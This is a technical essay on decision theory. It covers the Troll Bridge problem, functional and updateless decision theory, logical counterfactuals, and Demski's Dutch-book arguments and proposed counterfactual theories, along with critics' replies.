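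A similar graph for the first Troll Bridge would have an arrow from the consistency of PA to the program's proof search, and another from the search to the program's output. Cutting the second arrow makes crossing yield 10. In 2015, Eisenstat found that a logical equivalent of this operation was missing.

The method is incomplete because nobody has explained how to get the graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm inside other physical objects, even if an opponent had written it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. The graph must also represent opponents that aren't exact copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.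 To calculate these values, the agent needs a graph with a separate node for whatever decides whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's choice.

There is also no general rule for how changing one logical fact affects another. If the agent's choice were different, it is clear enough what would happen to a program that copies the agent, but less clear what would happen to one that never refers to the agent and bases its choice on a rough model of how such agents behave.

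Troll Bridge shows why a method can't simply draw an arrow for every provable implication. PA proves that if the first agent crosses, PA is inconsistent, so the method would make PA's consistency depend on the agent's output, and crossing would blow up the bridge in that graph. The graph above leaves that arrow out only because the person drawing it already believes that the dependence runs the other way. Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt, proof-based UDT, searches for implications directly instead of using a graph, so it runs into the original Troll Bridge argument again.

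### Functional decision theory

Like UDT, functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of the agent's decision function would give the best outcome. It treats the missing graph as an input. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought it into a philosophy journal.

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators compute 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other, because both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent, so the prediction and the choice depend on the same computation, as the two displays do. FDT therefore recommends taking one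 box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion has no such link to the decision, so FDT recommends smoking.

Let D be the output of the agent's decision function, V the utility it receives, and G a graph of the world's causal and logical dependences. FDT chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[V | do(D = a)].

Here "do" means setting D to a in G by cutting arrows in the same way. A more direct definition would use an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the agent's beliefs about a scenario in which that statement is true. Nobody knows how to define such an operator. Supplying G avoids the need for one, but whoever supplies G must already know what depends on what.

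Isaacs and Levinstein divide the facts into those downstream of the choice, which it influences, and those upstream, which it doesn't. CDT weights each upstream possibility K by its unconditional probability, Pr(K), and EDT weights it by Pr(K | act). FDT uses CDT's formula but counts different facts as upstream. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the prediction is upstream of the physical act but downstream of the decision function.

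For the first Troll Bridge, FDT gives the better answer only if the consistency of PA is upstream of the agent's decision in the graph. An agent that is 99% sure of PA's consistency then values crossing at 9.8, as in the ordinary calculation. If consistency is downstream, crossing would make PA inconsistent, so crossing is worth −10.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to imagine its decision function returning a different output while otherwise respecting logical and mathematical constraints. But "if the program crosses, PA is inconsistent" is a theorem of PA. An agent that respects this theorem expects an explosion if it crosses. If the agent may ignore the theorem, it needs to know which other constraints it may ignore.

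They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since people seem able to reason this way. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to evaluate only a limited kind of counterpossible, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent decided differently.

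The comparison with mathematicians helps less in Troll Bridge. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true can assume its negation and derive consequences. The agent does the same with "I cross" and derives that the bridge will blow up. Mathematical practice shows that people can reason from statements that may be impossible, but it gives no rule for ignoring some of the consequences.

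### The critics and the replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that there is no good model for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If suppositions in functional decision theory (FDT) worked this way, then in Newcomb's problem, if the agent took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

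Schwarz's second objection is that supposing a different output can make an agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of PA, which can entail that the program doesn't have that output. It is then certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs, carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities even under a supposition.

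The supposition may also change too much. FDT gives the same output for a given input wherever and whenever it is followed, so supposing a different output changes what every FDT agent in history did in the same situation. Schwarz imagines a man who wonders whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, although his decision cannot affect whether he was born. It is also unclear whether an agent that supposes a different output in one problem may hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If not, an action in one problem could look good because of what the agent would do in another.

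In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the moral philosopher William MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He argues that without an account of its counterfactuals, nobody can determine what FDT recommends, even in the cases that motivated it. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets a world with radically different laws of nature, perhaps without atoms. Such a world has no value, so it can't help anyone choose between boxes.

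He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each result if the sign means the same there as here, but it runs the same algorithm as ours in different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. On many accounts of computation, one process also runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, imagining a different decision would mean imagining a different economy.

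A commenter answered that a difference in notation doesn't matter, because the problem determines which interpretation is relevant. If the predictor's simulation returns "une boîte", the agent can match this with its own "one box". This seems right for the calculators, but it doesn't address the accidental match in the economy. Demski agreed that a satisfactory theory must not have that consequence. He regards FDT as an umbrella term for several theories, so some of its vagueness is deliberate.

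Demski's stronger reply to the charge that FDT relies on an account of logical counterfactuals it doesn't supply is that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar point in 2014. They noted that an action results from the behaviour of many transistors, and that it is not obvious how to represent it by a single node in a causal graph, particularly if some actions require more computation and could overheat the machine. Demski adds that a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent.

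Demski points to logical inductors, which keep many of the virtues of probability without assigning certainty to every consequence of the information they have. This answers part of Schwarz's second objection. But Demski acknowledges that inductors have so far provided only a kind of evidential conditional, which can differ from what FDT needs.

Demski accepts that the lack of a definition would be damning if any other approach could do without such a definition. He originally argued that every approach needs one, because physics is mathematics and physical counterfactuals are therefore ultimately mathematical. A commenter objected that a physical theory can describe how a system changes over time, so one can ask what would happen if the system's state suddenly changed. The sudden change would break a physical law but still be well defined. Demski then withdrew his argument.

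The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) argues that CDT holds fixed whatever does not causally depend on the act, and that these fixed facts need not include the initial conditions of the universe. A CDT agent therefore never has to imagine performing one act under initial conditions that guarantee another. According to the post, it is much more obscure how other necessary facts would differ if an algorithm had a different output.

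CDT can handle Troll Bridge without impossible suppositions. An agent can suppose that its body crosses the bridge, perhaps through a malfunction, while PA and its own earlier reasoning stay as they are. It then expects the bridge to hold if PA is consistent, so it crosses. But CDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy. People need logical counterfactuals here only if they reject those choices and want an agent that both crosses the bridge and takes one box.

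### Supposing a different program

Perhaps the agent can get both results by supposing something possible. Schwarz asks why FDT does not have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, even if they follow a theory other than FDT, so this supposition does not contradict mathematics.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique gives a similar version that uses only causal reasoning. Building an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem causes both the agent's choice and the predictor's expectation of it. The right action is then whatever the best agent to build would do. For the first Troll Bridge, a builder who is 99% sure that PA is consistent would write a program that crosses, and would expect a utility of 9.8. Similarly, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) describes the debate over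 FDT as an impasse and proposes treating FDT as a theory about commitment.

MacAskill prefers to evaluate dispositions and acts separately. He holds that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. This approach uses no impossible suppositions, but it doesn't make taking one box the right act at the time of choice. The builder's version does, but it has to specify what the builder doesn't know, because a builder who already knew the contents of the boxes would have no reason to build an agent that leaves money behind.

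In 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, developed a version of the problem for an agent that has read its own code. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that it returns X in that situation. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, that belief seems to require a world in which A returns Y, which is impossible.

Taylor's solution is to let the source code depend on the policy, because the same code cannot produce two policies. If the robot's policy had been to take Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have read B instead of A. On this view, the original question was mistaken to change the action but hold fixed what the robot saw. This solution fits UDT, which evaluates whole policies, but it gives up the natural assumption that what an agent observes can depend only on its earlier actions.

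This works well for the first Troll Bridge, where any program that crosses gets 10. It works less well for the probabilistic version, where two programs that cross can get different payoffs, so supposing a policy of crossing does not determine the payoff. We also have to specify which program the agent would have had, which brings back the question of which world is nearest.

Predictors cause a further problem. If the predictor copies the agent's code, changing the code changes the prediction, as UDT requires. But in Nesov's example, the predictor runs an unrelated-looking program that always gives the same output as the agent. If the agent had a different program, the predictor's program would presumably stay the same, and the two outputs might no longer match. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision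 function. They found that to keep the predictions accurate, the agent would have to imagine another counterpossible, in which everyone who predicts its actual function treats that function as if it behaved differently.

### Denying that there are facts to find

Taylor's other alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent chooses using the material implications it can establish before it knows what it will do, as in proof-based UDT.

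On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the traveller had crossed, so the traveller who refuses is not mistaken about it. A program that crosses would get 10 and this one gets 0, but comparing the two programs doesn't identify a false step in the traveller's reasoning. Spurious proofs also remain a danger.

Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe an environment with three actions, High, Medium and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. A proof-based evaluator looking for the program's best action can prove that the program never returns Medium. It can therefore prove the material implication that if the program returns Medium, the yield is 3. If it checks Medium before High, it picks Medium as the best action. Material implications are useless for comparing the actions here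 because the evaluator can prove which one the program takes.

Taylor had favoured nonrealism but came to prefer policy-dependent source code, partly because of this difficulty. Demski's reply to MacAskill suggests a middle position, in which logical counterfactuals are subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities. An agent could then have them even if there were no objective fact for them to match.

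## Counterfactuals learned from experience

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which Demski posted in April 2021, treats counterfactuals the way probability theory treats probabilities. The axioms of probability require the probabilities of rain and of no rain to add up to 1, but they allow one forecaster to put rain at 30% and another at 60%. Similarly, an agent may hold almost any belief about what would happen if it acted differently, provided that its beliefs meet a few constraints.

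Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for deciding by counterfactuals. Demski long resisted it because he thought someone would first have to find the correct logical counterfactuals. He changed his mind when he realised that Eisenstat saw no need for correct ones. Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that judges actions by counterfactuals kept separate from conditional probabilities, whether the counterfactuals follow physical causes, logical dependence or something else.

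### The step that fails

Let cf(a) be the utility an agent believes it would get if it took action a, and let ev(a) be the utility it expects given that it takes a. EDT picks the action with the highest ev, and CDT in Demski's broad sense picks the action with the highest cf.

The probabilistic agent in Troll Bridge chose actions by their expected value, ev. Once it had proved C, the statement that it gets −10 if it crosses, ev(cross) was −10. It could then cross only under the chicken rule, and the troll punished crossing for that reason.

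This chain fails for an agent that chooses by cf. A proof of C still lowers ev(cross) to −10, but no axiom requires cf(cross) to fall too. If cf(cross) stays at +10, the agent crosses because crossing looks profitable, and the bridge holds. A proof of C would then not make C true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

This agent respects logic, since it gives C probability one, but it does not treat a material implication as a fact about what would happen. Demski wanted a solution of this kind. An agent can also cross the bridge if its beliefs lag behind its proofs, but he finds that unprincipled. A closer link between beliefs and proofs generally makes an agent harder to exploit, and he knows of no principle of good reasoning that recommends a looser one.

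### The two theories Demski rejects

Permissive CDT allows almost any counterfactual belief. Its one firm axiom is that if the agent takes an action, then whatever would happen if it took that action does happen. For example, an agent that believes one-boxing would yield nothing learns that it was wrong if it takes one box and finds money. It can't discover errors this way in its beliefs about actions it never takes. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

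Permissive CDT has no chicken rule, and it doesn't explore at random because random trials can cause disasters. A permissive agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up by experimenting. This is safer, but an agent that wrongly believes an action is disastrous may never discover its mistake.

Under the inferential theory, an agent should reason about an action just as it would reason about new information, with no separate counterfactuals. Demski takes this to be the main intuition behind EDT. Almost every version of the theory gets Troll Bridge wrong, because the agent has proved that crossing implies an explosion, so it concludes from "I cross" that the bridge will explode. Demski thinks that Taylor's denial of counterfactual facts combines the inferential theory with the subjective view, although he considers the two very different.

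He rejects the inferential theory because of Troll Bridge, and permissive CDT mainly because of a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

### A bet against separate counterfactuals

Demski published a revised form of the argument in October 2020. It applies to any action that has a positive probability and for which cf and ev differ. Newcomb's problem is an example. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent holds the contents fixed when it considers its options, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take one box. It therefore thinks there is a 20% chance that the opaque box holds $10, so cf(one box) is $2. But ev(one box) is $10, because the predictor is never wrong.

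1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a certificate for $1. If the agent takes one box, the certificate pays whatever the agent finds there, minus $2. If the agent takes both boxes, it pays nothing.
2. The agent values the certificate by its ordinary probabilities. With a probability of 20% it takes one box, finds $10 and collects $8. The certificate is worth 0.2 × $8 = $1.60, so the agent buys it.
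3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers 50 cents to buy the certificate back. The agent now reasons by counterfactuals. If it took one box, it would expect to find $2, so the certificate would be worth $2 − $2 = $0. If it took both, the certificate would also be worth nothing.
4. The agent sells, whichever action it prefers. It has paid $1 and recovered 50 cents.

The agent ends up with 50 cents less than it would have without the bets, whatever it does with the boxes. The bookmaker needs only the agent's own figures, not a prediction of its choice. If cf(a) were higher than ev(a), the bookmaker would reverse the certificate. In general, the certificate is worth P(a) × |cf(a) − ev(a)| in advance and nothing at the moment of choice, so less likely actions allow smaller losses.

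*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reaches a related result about causal decision theory in the usual sense. It describes a single choice in which following the theory loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book spread over time.

### How strong is the Dutch book?

The argument depends on the 20% chance of one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can calculate that taking both boxes is always worth $1 more than taking one, and so be certain of taking both. One-boxing then has probability zero, so the certificate is worthless from the start and the agent won't pay for it. Demski grants this. For an agent that knows its choice, the argument shows only that cf and ev agree about the action it will take. He answers that realistic agents are rarely certain, since even a logical inductor does not usually know exactly what its own prices will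 be. This answer is reasonable for hard decisions but less convincing for Newcomb's problem, where comparing the options takes one line of arithmetic.

The 20% might instead come from random exploration, as one reader pointed out. Suppose the agent takes one box only when a random draw makes it do so, and keeps the certificate in those rounds. It then gains $8 − $1 = $7 in those rounds and loses 50 cents in the other 80%, when it sells. Its average gain is 0.2 × $7 − 0.8 × $0.50 = $1, so the bookmaker has no sure profit. Demski replied that the explorer avoids the sure loss only because it sometimes departs from CDT. CDT itself recommends selling in every round, and he thinks a theory of rational choice should never recommend a sure loss.

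Some readers thought the agent might reasonably change its mind between the two offers. Demski points out that it observes nothing between them, and that it would be wrong to buy a bet it was certain to regret whatever it learned. This suggests a way to avoid the loss, because an agent that looks ahead can see that it will sell the certificate for 50 cents, and so refuse to pay $1 for it. But it then turns down a bet that its own probabilities favour, because it expects to undervalue the bet later.

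Finally, the argument assumes that owning the certificate does not influence the choice of boxes. Demski suggests dividing all the stakes by 1,000, so that the bets matter less than the boxes. This works unless two actions are almost exactly tied.

In his earlier post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski was unsure how much weight such arguments deserve. He noted that an EDT agent also makes plans it later wants to abandon, even though nobody can exploit it in this way. By 2021 he considered the argument "fairly damning" for permissive CDT. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat, who had long favoured something like permissive CDT, eventually accepted the argument too.

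The Dutch book shows at most that cf(a) and ev(a) should be equal for any action the agent might take. Two separate calculations can give the same number, so the Dutch book doesn't show that an agent should choose by conditional probabilities.

### Agreement in practice, difference in a hypothetical

Demski's own proposal relies on that possibility. The two expectations should agree in the situations an agent actually faces, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other, so they may differ inside a hypothetical. His proof of concept is an agent that starts with cf(cross) = ev(cross) = +10 and cf(stream) = ev(stream) = 0.

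1. Suppose that C is provable.
2. The agent respects logic, so ev(cross) falls to −10.
3. Nothing forces cf(cross) to change, so it stays at +10, and the agent crosses because crossing looks better than the stream.
4. The troll destroys the bridge only for a bad reason, and this is not one. The bridge holds, and the agent gets +10.
5. A proof of C therefore would not make C true, and the Löbian argument for C fails.
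6. Without a proof of C, nothing brings ev(cross) down. It can stay at +10, the same as cf(cross).

The two figures differ only in steps 2 to 5, which describe a situation that never arises. In the actual situation they agree, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

The troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever cf(cross) and ev(cross) differ. Demski considers this unfair, because the troll would then punish everyone who decides differently from EDT, which doesn't cross anyway.

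The proof of concept treats +10 as just a number, whereas permissive CDT builds its expectations from statements such as "if the agent crossed, it would get +10". The difference matters if the troll punishes an agent for crossing when it gave crossing probability zero. Suppose the agent is certain that it would get +10 if it crossed, and C is provable. Crossing yields +10 by the axiom of permissive CDT but −10 by C, so the agent must be certain that it will not cross. It crosses anyway, because it chooses by counterfactuals, and the troll destroys the bridge. So if C is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem applies again.

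A little doubt can prevent this. If the agent gives the statement a probability of 90%, and otherwise expects −10, crossing still has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The agent can then give crossing a probability of up to 10% even if C is provable, and the troll spares it. Demski left open which axioms for permissive CDT allow a safe crossing.

In the discussion of Demski's post, a reader suggested that counterfactuals should be numbers, like conditional probabilities, rather than statements. Demski had hoped the two would be equivalent. Stalnaker once proposed that the conditional probability of B given A is the probability of the statement "if A, then B". A die roll shows the difficulty. The probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. But the statement "if even, then six" should have probability 1 if the roll is a six and 0 if it isn't, so its overall probability is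 that of a six, 1/6. Demski accepts that this seems to defeat Stalnaker's proposal and suspects that his own hope for counterfactuals may be just as mistaken.

### How the two expectations could come to agree

The counterfactual and conditional expectations of Demski's simple agent match at the start by luck, but a general theory needs a reason for them to match. He calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory. It would add constraints to permissive CDT so that the two expectations converge when the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not be so strong that a proof of C forces cf(cross) down to −10.

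Curiosity could produce part of the convergence. If cf and ev keep differing on an action, cf is wrong under one of the agent's hypotheses, and trying the action would test that hypothesis. An agent that cares enough about the future will keep running such tests unless it fears a trap, meaning a mistake it could never recover from. An agent that fears traps may have to leave the difference unresolved.

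Newcomblike problems are harder, because the payoff of an action can depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Demski works through a repeated game with the same $1 and $10 boxes and a perfect predictor. Let p be the agent's probability, just before it chooses, that it will take one box. Two hypotheses compete in its market of beliefs:

| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
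| If it took one box | $10 × p | $10 |
| If it took both boxes | $1 + $10 × p | $1 |

The contents of the opaque box depend on the choice under the logical hypothesis but not under the physical hypothesis. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis expects to get $1 more by taking both boxes, so its only reason to take one box is to learn something.

If the agent is nearly certain to take both boxes, p is close to zero. Both hypotheses then predict about $1 for two-boxing, so the payoff does little to help the agent tell which is correct. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the agent almost never tries.

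If p is one half, the physical and logical hypotheses make different predictions about both actions. The physical hypothesis predicts $5 and $6, and the logical hypothesis predicts $10 and $1. The logical hypothesis will be right about whichever action the agent takes, so one would expect its supporters to grow rich.

According to Demski's analysis, a trader who believes the logical hypothesis makes no net profit when the physical hypothesis controls the prices. Suppose the trader buys a share in the one-box payoff for $5 and sells a share in the two-box payoff for $6. The agent takes one box and finds $10, so the trader gains $5 on the share it bought. But the two-box share still exists, and because the opaque box is now known to have been full, its market price rises to $11, the estimated payoff for taking both boxes. The trader sold that share for $6, so it loses $5.

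The trader also breaks even in the other case. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1, so the trader gains $5 on the two-box share. Once the market prices in that the opaque box was empty, the one-box share falls from $5 to $0, and the trader loses $5. Betting on only one of the actions doesn't help either. The one-box share rises to $10 or falls to $0 with equal probability, so $5 is a fair price for it. To make a profit, the trader would have to predict the agent's choices better than the market does.

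An agent with permissive CDT may therefore never learn that one-boxing earns more. Over 100 rounds, it could collect about $100 by taking both boxes, while an agent that always took one box would collect $1,000. The two-boxing agent never observes what one-boxing would have earned, so it keeps believing that taking both boxes gains it an extra dollar.

This argument is not a proof. A reader objected that if a bet never pays out, its price could settle anywhere between what the two kinds of trader would accept. If the price of the untaken option did not move, the trader would keep its winnings. Demski replied that the price should move, because supporters of the physical hypothesis treat the agent's choice as evidence about the box. But he said he had merely tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose, and that he would be glad if the reader were right.

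Eisenstat once defended the agent's refusal to learn. The agent might suspect that the predictor fills the opaque box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski agrees that nobody could learn in that situation, but he doesn't think the possibility justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary game.

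A human supervisor could provide some of the missing feedback. Demski suggests that the supervisor might correct the counterfactual beliefs that look most clearly wrong, including beliefs about actions the agent did not take. The supervisor could not do this for every decision, and would need to know the right answers.

### Bets with a refund

Demski's other idea is to refund a bet about an action when the agent doesn't take that action. In the game above, the trader again bets at $5 and $6. Whether the agent takes one box or both, the trader gains $5 on the bet about that action and gets its stake in the other bet back. It gains in every such round, at the expense of the physical hypothesis. In time, the market should learn that one-boxing pays.

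Ordinary conditional bets are already refunded if their condition is false, but using them would bring back the Troll Bridge problem. In a logical inductor, a trader uses separate shares to build a bet that the bridge will hold, conditional on the agent crossing. One of these shares pays if the agent crosses and the bridge holds. A proof of C rules out that outcome, so the share's price falls to zero. So does the conditional probability of a safe crossing, even if the agent has crossed safely many times.

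Demski therefore wants a conditional contract that traders cannot split into parts. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents, pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, pays nothing if the agent crosses safely, and returns the 20 cents if the agent stays off. A trader who has seen a proof of C buys 100 of them for $20. The trader gets the $20 back if the agent stays off the bridge, loses it if the agent crosses safely, and makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. The proof alone does not guarantee a profit, so it need not move the price.

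Demski's proposal gives up the usual formula for conditional probability. Many philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because it divides by zero when the condition has probability zero, but they accept it in every other case. Demski would let the contract price differ from the formula even when the condition has a positive probability, which he expects to be a more radical departure.

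The contracts probably still need the chicken rule. If the agent is certain not to take an action, everyone who bets on that action expects a refund, so the agent learns nothing from the price. Demski doesn't think the rule makes the Troll Bridge argument work again. If the agent crosses, it may have followed the chicken rule, or it may have seen a higher contract price for crossing. The higher price is a good reason to cross, so crossing no longer implies that something has gone wrong.

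In the discussion, Demski admitted the idea "sounds like a huge hack". He thinks someone may have worked out such contracts for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct them.

### Ignoring a proof

A commenter pressed Demski on how the agent is supposed to reason about counterfactuals. A fixed belief that crossing yields +10 did not seem reasonable to the commenter, even if it gets the agent across. An agent that thinks about what would happen presumably draws inferences using some system of rules, X.

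The commenter then changed the troll's rule so that it destroys the bridge if X is inconsistent. The original proof works again with X in place of PA, so X proves that crossing yields −10. Moving the counterfactuals into a separate system therefore works only if X lacks something that PA has. If anyone knew what that was, the agent could use the weaker logic for everything.

Demski agreed that the argument works if X resembles PA. He plans to make X extremely weak, since logical counterfactuals may break the laws of logic anyway. But he conceded that an agent could still be vulnerable if it learns to trust PA-like rules, or if wealth is initially distributed wrongly among its traders. His theory permits a rational agent to cross the bridge but does not require it to.

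They also disagreed about where the error in the original proof lies. Demski suggested it is the inference from "the agent will not both cross and survive" to "the agent would not survive if it crossed". The commenter thought this only restated his proposal to choose by counterfactuals. If nobody can identify a bad inference in the proof, an agent that learns to make good inferences should also learn to make the ones in the proof.

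The commenter added that an agent could equally well start out believing that crossing yields −10. Its expectations would then never lead it to cross, and the belief would be correct, because such an agent could cross only for a bad reason. In Demski's proof of concept, the outcome therefore depends on the starting belief. This is progress by his own standard, but it leaves the logical agent no better off than the simple reinforcement learner, which crosses if it starts out optimistic.

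### Bookmakers inside the world

The same commenter doubted the Dutch book argument because the traders and bookmakers in such arguments stand outside the world they bet on. The bets are supposed to leave everything else unchanged, and someone settles them at the end. An agent that is part of its world has no such outside party. Demski called this a sensible position and compared it to Garrabrant's. According to Demski, Garrabrant would reserve probability for things that the agent's choice does not affect, and would look for another concept to describe the consequences of actions.

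Demski did not claim that the Dutch book should convince everyone, but he argued that probabilistic reasoning, suitably generalised, is powerful enough that keeping its assumptions is better than questioning them all. He put more hope in a theorem about learning. In Troll Bridge, the agent never learns what would happen if it crossed deliberately, because it refuses to try. A proof that agents of some kind always learn what such actions would lead to, at least where there are no traps, would rule out many of these problems at once without relying on a Dutch book.

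### The infra-Bayesian reply

Vanessa Kosoy already seeks theorems of this type in her work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning. Infra-Bayesian agents use partial hypotheses that constrain what the world may do without describing it completely. If the world satisfies one of these hypotheses, the agent should eventually earn at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees. Demski had written that the theory did not respect logic in the sense needed to solve Troll Bridge. Kosoy asked him for a simple case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for that reason.

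He had none, and said he did not want to argue that such an agent is defective. He thought it might be impossible to pose Troll Bridge to it in an interesting form. In the obvious translation, the troll punishes exploration, which he considered a different problem. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed there.

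Demski thinks this would still leave the puzzle open. He expects a highly capable learning agent to use something like logical reasoning internally, even if its designers never mention logic. If that agent crosses the bridge, there should be an explanation of how its reasoning avoids the Löbian argument, and a guarantee about its long-run reward doesn't explain this. He thinks anyone interested in counterfactuals should want such an explanation, but he doesn't claim that making AI systems safe requires one.

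Kosoy also questioned using traders to test rationality. She saw no reason for an agent to care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer, and thought that standards for beliefs should come from what helps the agent act well. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the approach. The objection also applies to his Dutch book, though an agent that keeps choosing $1 over $10 does badly even if no bookmaker exists. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge in an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic but did not know what would result, and neither she nor Demski showed that the problem disappears.

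### An unfinished theory

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* opens with Demski's claim that he had considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from some mathematics. In the discussion he said that he should have put this more modestly. The missing mathematics includes the axioms, the proof that the two expectations converge, and a working version of the refundable contract. He also wanted to know whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep such a theory. He expected permissive CDT to do badly on this test, because an agent that foresees Newcomblike problems has reason to change. Even a complete version of the theory would not cover problems that require logical updatelessness.

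Nobody appears to have published the construction since. Later readers asked whether anyone had seriously attempted it. One of them offered a theory of logical counterfactuals with which an agent would reportedly cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but the theory was not yet fully formalised and had no account of learning.

On 27 January 2026, a commenter linked to Demski's post under an article about Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude. The article called functional decision theory correct despite its open problems. The commenter replied that decision theory is not solved and cited a list of researchers' positions, including Demski's admission that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". The quotation is weak evidence of his present view, since it dates from 2021 and Claude had compiled the list.

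The commenter also mentioned a newer proposal that avoids logical counterfactuals by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running. The agent considers each action by updating its beliefs as though it had learned that it would take that action. This is the inferential theory again, so the agent's behaviour at the bridge would depend on how closely its beliefs follow its proofs.

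## Evidential and counterfactual versions of updateless decision theory compared

Both versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) choose a policy using the agent's prior beliefs, but they differ in what the agent supposes when it considers a policy. Let D be the output of the agent's decision algorithm, U its utility and π a policy. The evidential version of UDT chooses the π with the highest value of

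E[U | D = π].

The counterfactual version chooses the π with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = π)].

The evidential version of updateless decision theory treats the output of the agent's decision procedure as something the agent learns. The counterfactual version sets the output to the policy π, as in functional decision theory, and doesn't change anything that does not depend on the output.

People disagree about which of these is the real UDT. *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (riceissa, 2019) lists every version of UDT under logical counterfactuals. In the comments, Wei Dai wrote that he had originally specified UDT as evidential-style conditioning under uncertainty about mathematics. He still preferred this version because it was simpler and he knew of no compelling argument for the counterfactual version. He added that his preferred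 version had unresolved problems and that he supported work on the alternative. According to Nate Soares, this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory.

The evidential version requires the agent to be unsure of its own output. The counterfactual version does not require this uncertainty, but it still lacks an agreed account of what depends on the output.

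### Choosing a policy before looking

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, shows why an agent might ignore what it has seen. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this before it sees the coin land heads.

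An agent that updates on the coin compares losing $10 with losing nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked before the flip:

- Pay after heads: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45.
- Refuse after heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

The agent therefore pays, even though it knows that paying gains nothing in the world it is in. Both versions of UDT give these figures, because the agent learns nothing about the coin, only what Omega predicts, when it learns that the algorithm outputs "pay", and setting the output to "pay" changes only the prediction.

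In Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, an agent chooses only its action for the current observation. Demski and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it gives probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $10 × q for green and $5 × (1 − q) for red, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. A UDT 1.1 agent avoids the problem by choosing its responses to both occasions together.

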